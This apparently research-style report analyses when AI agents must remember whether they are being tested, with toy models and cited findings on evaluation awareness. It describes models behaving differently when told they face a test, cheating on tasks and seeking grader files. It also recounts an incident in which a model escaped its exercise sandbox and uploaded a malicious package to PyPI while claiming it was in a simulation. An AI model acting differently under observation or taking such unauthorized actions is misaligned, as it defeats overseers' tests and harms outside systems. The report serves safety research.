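Without evidence about its situation, an agent's belief stays at its starting odds, so it has nothing to record. If the agent can still see the evidence when it decides, it can look instead of remembering. For example, an agent that can open the folder containing a test's grading script doesn't need to remember seeing the script earlier. If no decision depends on the situation, the agent can forget it without loss. When the agent does need to remember its situation, the memory has to last from the first useful evidence to the last decision that depends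 on it, which may be a few steps or a whole session.

The third condition is a matter of degree. The following example and its numbers are invented for this report. Half of all sessions are tests and half are deployment. A notice at the start identifies the situation correctly 90% of the time, then disappears. The agent then does one task, earning 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. The right action differs between tests and deployment in a share f of tasks. In the rest it is the same, and the agent knows it.

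An agent that remembers the notice earns 1 − 0.1f on average, and one that ignores it earns 1 − 0.5f, so ignoring it costs 0.4f:

| Share of tasks where the situation matters | Score with memory | Score without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.004 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To get the best possible score, the agent needs one bit of memory in every row except the last, where it needs none. If it may score 0.01 below the best, it needs no memory when f is 2.5% or less. The regime-tracking corollary has the same limitation, since under it an agent must distinguish regimes only to the extent that confusing them adds regret.

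Developers are aiming for the last row. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which asks them to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested. Cheema calls this property evaluation invariance. If the rewards in training matched this aim exactly, they would create no demand for tracking whether a situation is a test.

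The loss also depends on how common each situation is. Suppose only 5% of sessions are tests. After a notice that reads "test", the probability of a test is only 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 0.32, so the agent should act as if in deployment whatever the notice indicated. Remembering the notice then doesn't help, even if f is 100%. But if the right action earned ten times as much in a test, the agent should act on the notice, since 0.32 × 10 is more than 0.68 × 1. A rare situation therefore creates a memory demand only if the evidence for it is strong or the stakes are high.

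### Situations that no agent can tell apart

Suppose a test has the same interface as deployment, so that every course of action leads to the same probabilities of observations in both. No observation then changes the agent's belief about whether it is in a test. Rosas and colleagues point out that greater intelligence wouldn't help the agent tell the two apart.

An agent in this position can still hold a belief about its situation. If it has learned that 30% of sessions are tests, it can assign a 30% probability to being in one. But this number is the same in every session, so it belongs in its weights. If tests and other sessions reward different actions but the agent doesn't see the reward, the best it can do is choose one policy for the mixture.

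The limit requires an exact match, and small differences add up. Suppose some detail appears in 51% of observations in a simulation and 49% in the real world, independently each time. An agent that starts from even odds and keeps a running tally needs about 5,700 observations on average to become 99% confident of the truth, while one that forgets each observation never gets beyond 51% confidence. An imperfect simulation can therefore create a demand for memory, because each clue is too weak to be enough by itself.

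The match also has to hold for every course of action. Two situations may look alike under everything an agent ordinarily does but give different results in a deliberate experiment. Only an agent that runs the experiment can tell them apart.

### Predicting text and earning reward

Developers usually train a language model first to predict the next token in a large collection of text, and later to maximise reward. These two stages favour different memories.

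Training a model to predict text rewards it for remembering anything that helps predict later text. In the illustration above, suppose f is zero, but test transcripts end with a score while deployment transcripts end with thanks from a user. Remembering the notice lowers a predictor's loss on the ending by about 0.53 bits, the mutual information between a 90% reliable sign and what it indicates. An agent trained only by reward gains nothing from the same memory. So even if reward training creates no demand for a variable, the model may already track it from pretraining, and reward training may not remove it. In the T-mazes of Lambrechts and colleagues, for example, information about irrelevant variables fell during training but did not disappear.

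Reward training may not demand that an agent distinguish tests from deployment. If every session is a training session, this distinction never varies and has zero entropy. However, environments do vary in how they score the agent's work, such as whether the grader checks for a particular shortcut. This gives the agent a reason to track what kind of grader it faces, which could later look like an ability to recognise tests.

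Some evidence fits this account. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk about tests by Apollo Research, compares two versions of one model from a long run of reward training. Signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one. Some of the researchers' alignment training also at least doubled these signs. Hobbhahn reports that models searched for files with names such as "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

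The rise suggests that reward training can strengthen evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show that training created a new variable. The researchers read the models' written reasoning, and training may have made the late version more likely to write down what the early version already represented. To attribute the rise to memory demand, one would also need to know how much of the reward depended on recognising the grader and whether the clues had gone out of view by then.

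### What a model's suspicion can show

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports results from the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

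The model raised the possibility very often in that test, but how well its suspicion tracked its situation depends on how often it does the same in real use. If that rate were also 96%, its suspicion would give no information about the situation. If the rate were 5%, and half of all sessions were tests, the suspicion would give about 0.74 bits of information out of a possible 1.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research which found that models could distinguish evaluations from real deployment fairly well. Real tests therefore contain clues, so the first condition holds at least in part. But a model can classify a transcript in front of it without remembering anything. It may work out the answer only because someone has asked, then make no further use of it.

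A model may also have such a variable without mentioning it. *where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions a Mythos model whose behaviour showed awareness of a test, though its written reasoning did not. Models can also now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before could solve ones that would take the student about 6 minutes. Tracking whether a session is a test probably takes much less computation than solving such problems.

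Internal readouts avoid relying on what a model writes. cheema describes a method from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the document that reports its safety tests. An investigator, equipped with tools for interpreting the network's activations, reviews each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect an internal recognition of the test to a particular choice the model made. The shares of transcripts with such scores were:

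| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These scores are more relevant to the theory because they link a representation to an action. But every transcript came from an audit, so the scores don't show whether the representation is absent in ordinary use. Nor do they show that it lasts, since the network could form it afresh from the text at each step. As cheema points out, the system card gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

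Experiments that change what a model believes about its situation can measure that effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Some runs added a line at the start of the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. This reduced the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, compared with a drop from 57% to only 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

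peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial environment. If they hold up, the newer model's behaviour depends strongly on whether it has been informed of a test, which is the dependence that evaluation invariance is supposed to rule out. Hobbhahn reports a similar effect in an earlier model, where removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Neither result demonstrates memory. In peralice's experiment, the extra line was part of the prompt, so the model could reread it before every action.

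### Models that discounted signs of the real world

Evaluation awareness can also fail in the opposite way, when a model treats the real world as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

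Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether it could have recognised that the system was real, Anthropic showed the results of its actions to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original transcript, the model had clearly recognised such signs only 1% of the time. A second model, which Anthropic used for internal research, spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet was real. It counted 31% of its observations as evidence of a real system, compared with 66% when a separate copy saw them individually.

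The interface limit doesn't explain these errors. A perfect replica of the internet would have produced the same observations, so no evidence could strictly rule one out. But an agent that initially gave the real internet a 1% probability would raise it to 56% after seven independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in the simulations it considered plausible. The signs in the transcript were not all independent, but there were hundreds of them. The model could recognise this evidence in isolation, yet its stated belief hardly changed.

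A variable can therefore last without tracking the situation. "This is a simulation" persisted in the model's reasoning for well over a thousand actions, but it behaved more like a fixed assumption than a belief state, which new evidence should change. If such notices in a prompt were nearly always true during training, a model could get almost as much reward by trusting them as by checking them. Whether this was the cause is unknown. Anthropic found no single root cause, though it notes that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and lacked an intended solution within its scope.

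What the model wrote also did not reliably predict what it would do. Anthropic added clues that the internet was real and reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload. The model mentioned this possibility in about 88% of runs with the clues, up from 11% without them, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

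Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same mismatch when they studied a separate incident at AISI. In simulated replications, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

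Anthropic also looked for the belief inside the network, using a tool that converts activations into descriptions in ordinary language. At 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's description indicated that they were real. This could mean that the network represented the truth while the model wrote the opposite. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. As with the readouts from small networks, even a reliable readout would need a follow-up intervention to show that the belief affected the model's actions.

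### One session or many

Within a session, a language model can usually reread everything that has happened and work out its situation again at each step, so a consistent answer doesn't prove that the network carries that answer forward. The model may also fail to use information that is in its context. In one test, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between, although the reminder was still in its context.

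Memory becomes necessary when old text drops out of view. In long sessions, the software around a model replaces the earlier transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure later fell to between 5% and 25%, dropped to almost zero after the first compaction, and jumped to about 40% after the second. These changes suggest that the answers depended heavily on the wording in the context. An agent with a stable record of its situation should have given similar answers before and after each compaction.

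Memory across sessions is a separate requirement. If a model's weights stay fixed between sessions, it can learn about an earlier session only from something stored outside it, such as a file of notes. Such a record is useful only if the situation tends to persist. Suppose there are two equally common situations, and each new session keeps the previous one with probability 0.9. A model that identified its situation with certainty in one session could guess correctly 90% of the time in the next session, 70% four sessions later and 55% ten sessions later. If each session's situation were independent of the last, the record would be no use, however much the model needed to know its situation within each session.

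Further training can also carry information between sessions by changing the weights. This training is more likely to teach a model a general rule, such as which kinds of prompt usually come from tests, than to store a record of the model's present circumstances. The incidents provide no evidence about memory across sessions, because each involved a single copy of a model working alone.

### How far a prediction can go

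The theory implies that if an agent would lose a lot of reward by ignoring its situation, and the clues to that situation disappear before they matter, then an agent that still performs well must be retaining information about its situation in some form. An agent may also retain information that its training never required, so finding it there doesn't show that the environment demanded it.

Even the first half can't yet be applied to a frontier model, because no one has published a measurement of the memory demand of the environments in which developers train such models. The methods for estimating it have worked mainly in small environments with known rules. Without such a measurement, the theory can't explain why a line about testing changed Fable 5.2's behaviour so much more than Fable 5.1's. The cause could be a new demand in training, better use of an old ability, or a difference in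 how readily each model treated the line as true.

A model may also learn to track its own situation from other data. If it has read many descriptions of AI tests, it may recognise a test without ever being rewarded for doing so. It may also have learned a general skill, such as inferring from a few clues who wrote a document and why, that works equally well on its own situation. The memory demand of the reward-training environment alone would then predict very little about whether the model tracks its situation.

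An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train copies of one pretrained model by reward on sessions like those in the illustration, with f set to 0%, 1%, 10%, 50% or 100%. After the notice disappears, the rest of the context would disappear too, except for a short note the model writes for itself. The situation could then influence the task only through this note. To check that the model uses the note, the researchers would swap notes between sessions and see whether the actions change accordingly. This test would work even if the note recorded the situation in a code no one could read.

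Half of the copies would receive notices about tests and deployment. The other half would receive notices naming one of two invented warehouses that the pretraining text never mentions. If memory demand determines what a model tracks, neither kind of situation should appear in the notes when f is zero, and both should appear more often as f rises. If the ability carries over from pretraining, the notes should mention tests even when f is zero, but not warehouses.

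The theory also predicts how often an agent can lose the notice and still score within 0.01 of the best: at most 5% of sessions when f is 50%, at most 25% when f is 10%, and every session when f is 1%. A copy that met this standard while losing the notice more often than these limits allow would show that information about the situation was reaching the task by some other route.

To apply the results to a frontier model, its developer would also have to estimate f for the real training environments. One way would be to take a sample of tasks, change only the clues about the situation, and check how often the highest-scoring action changes.
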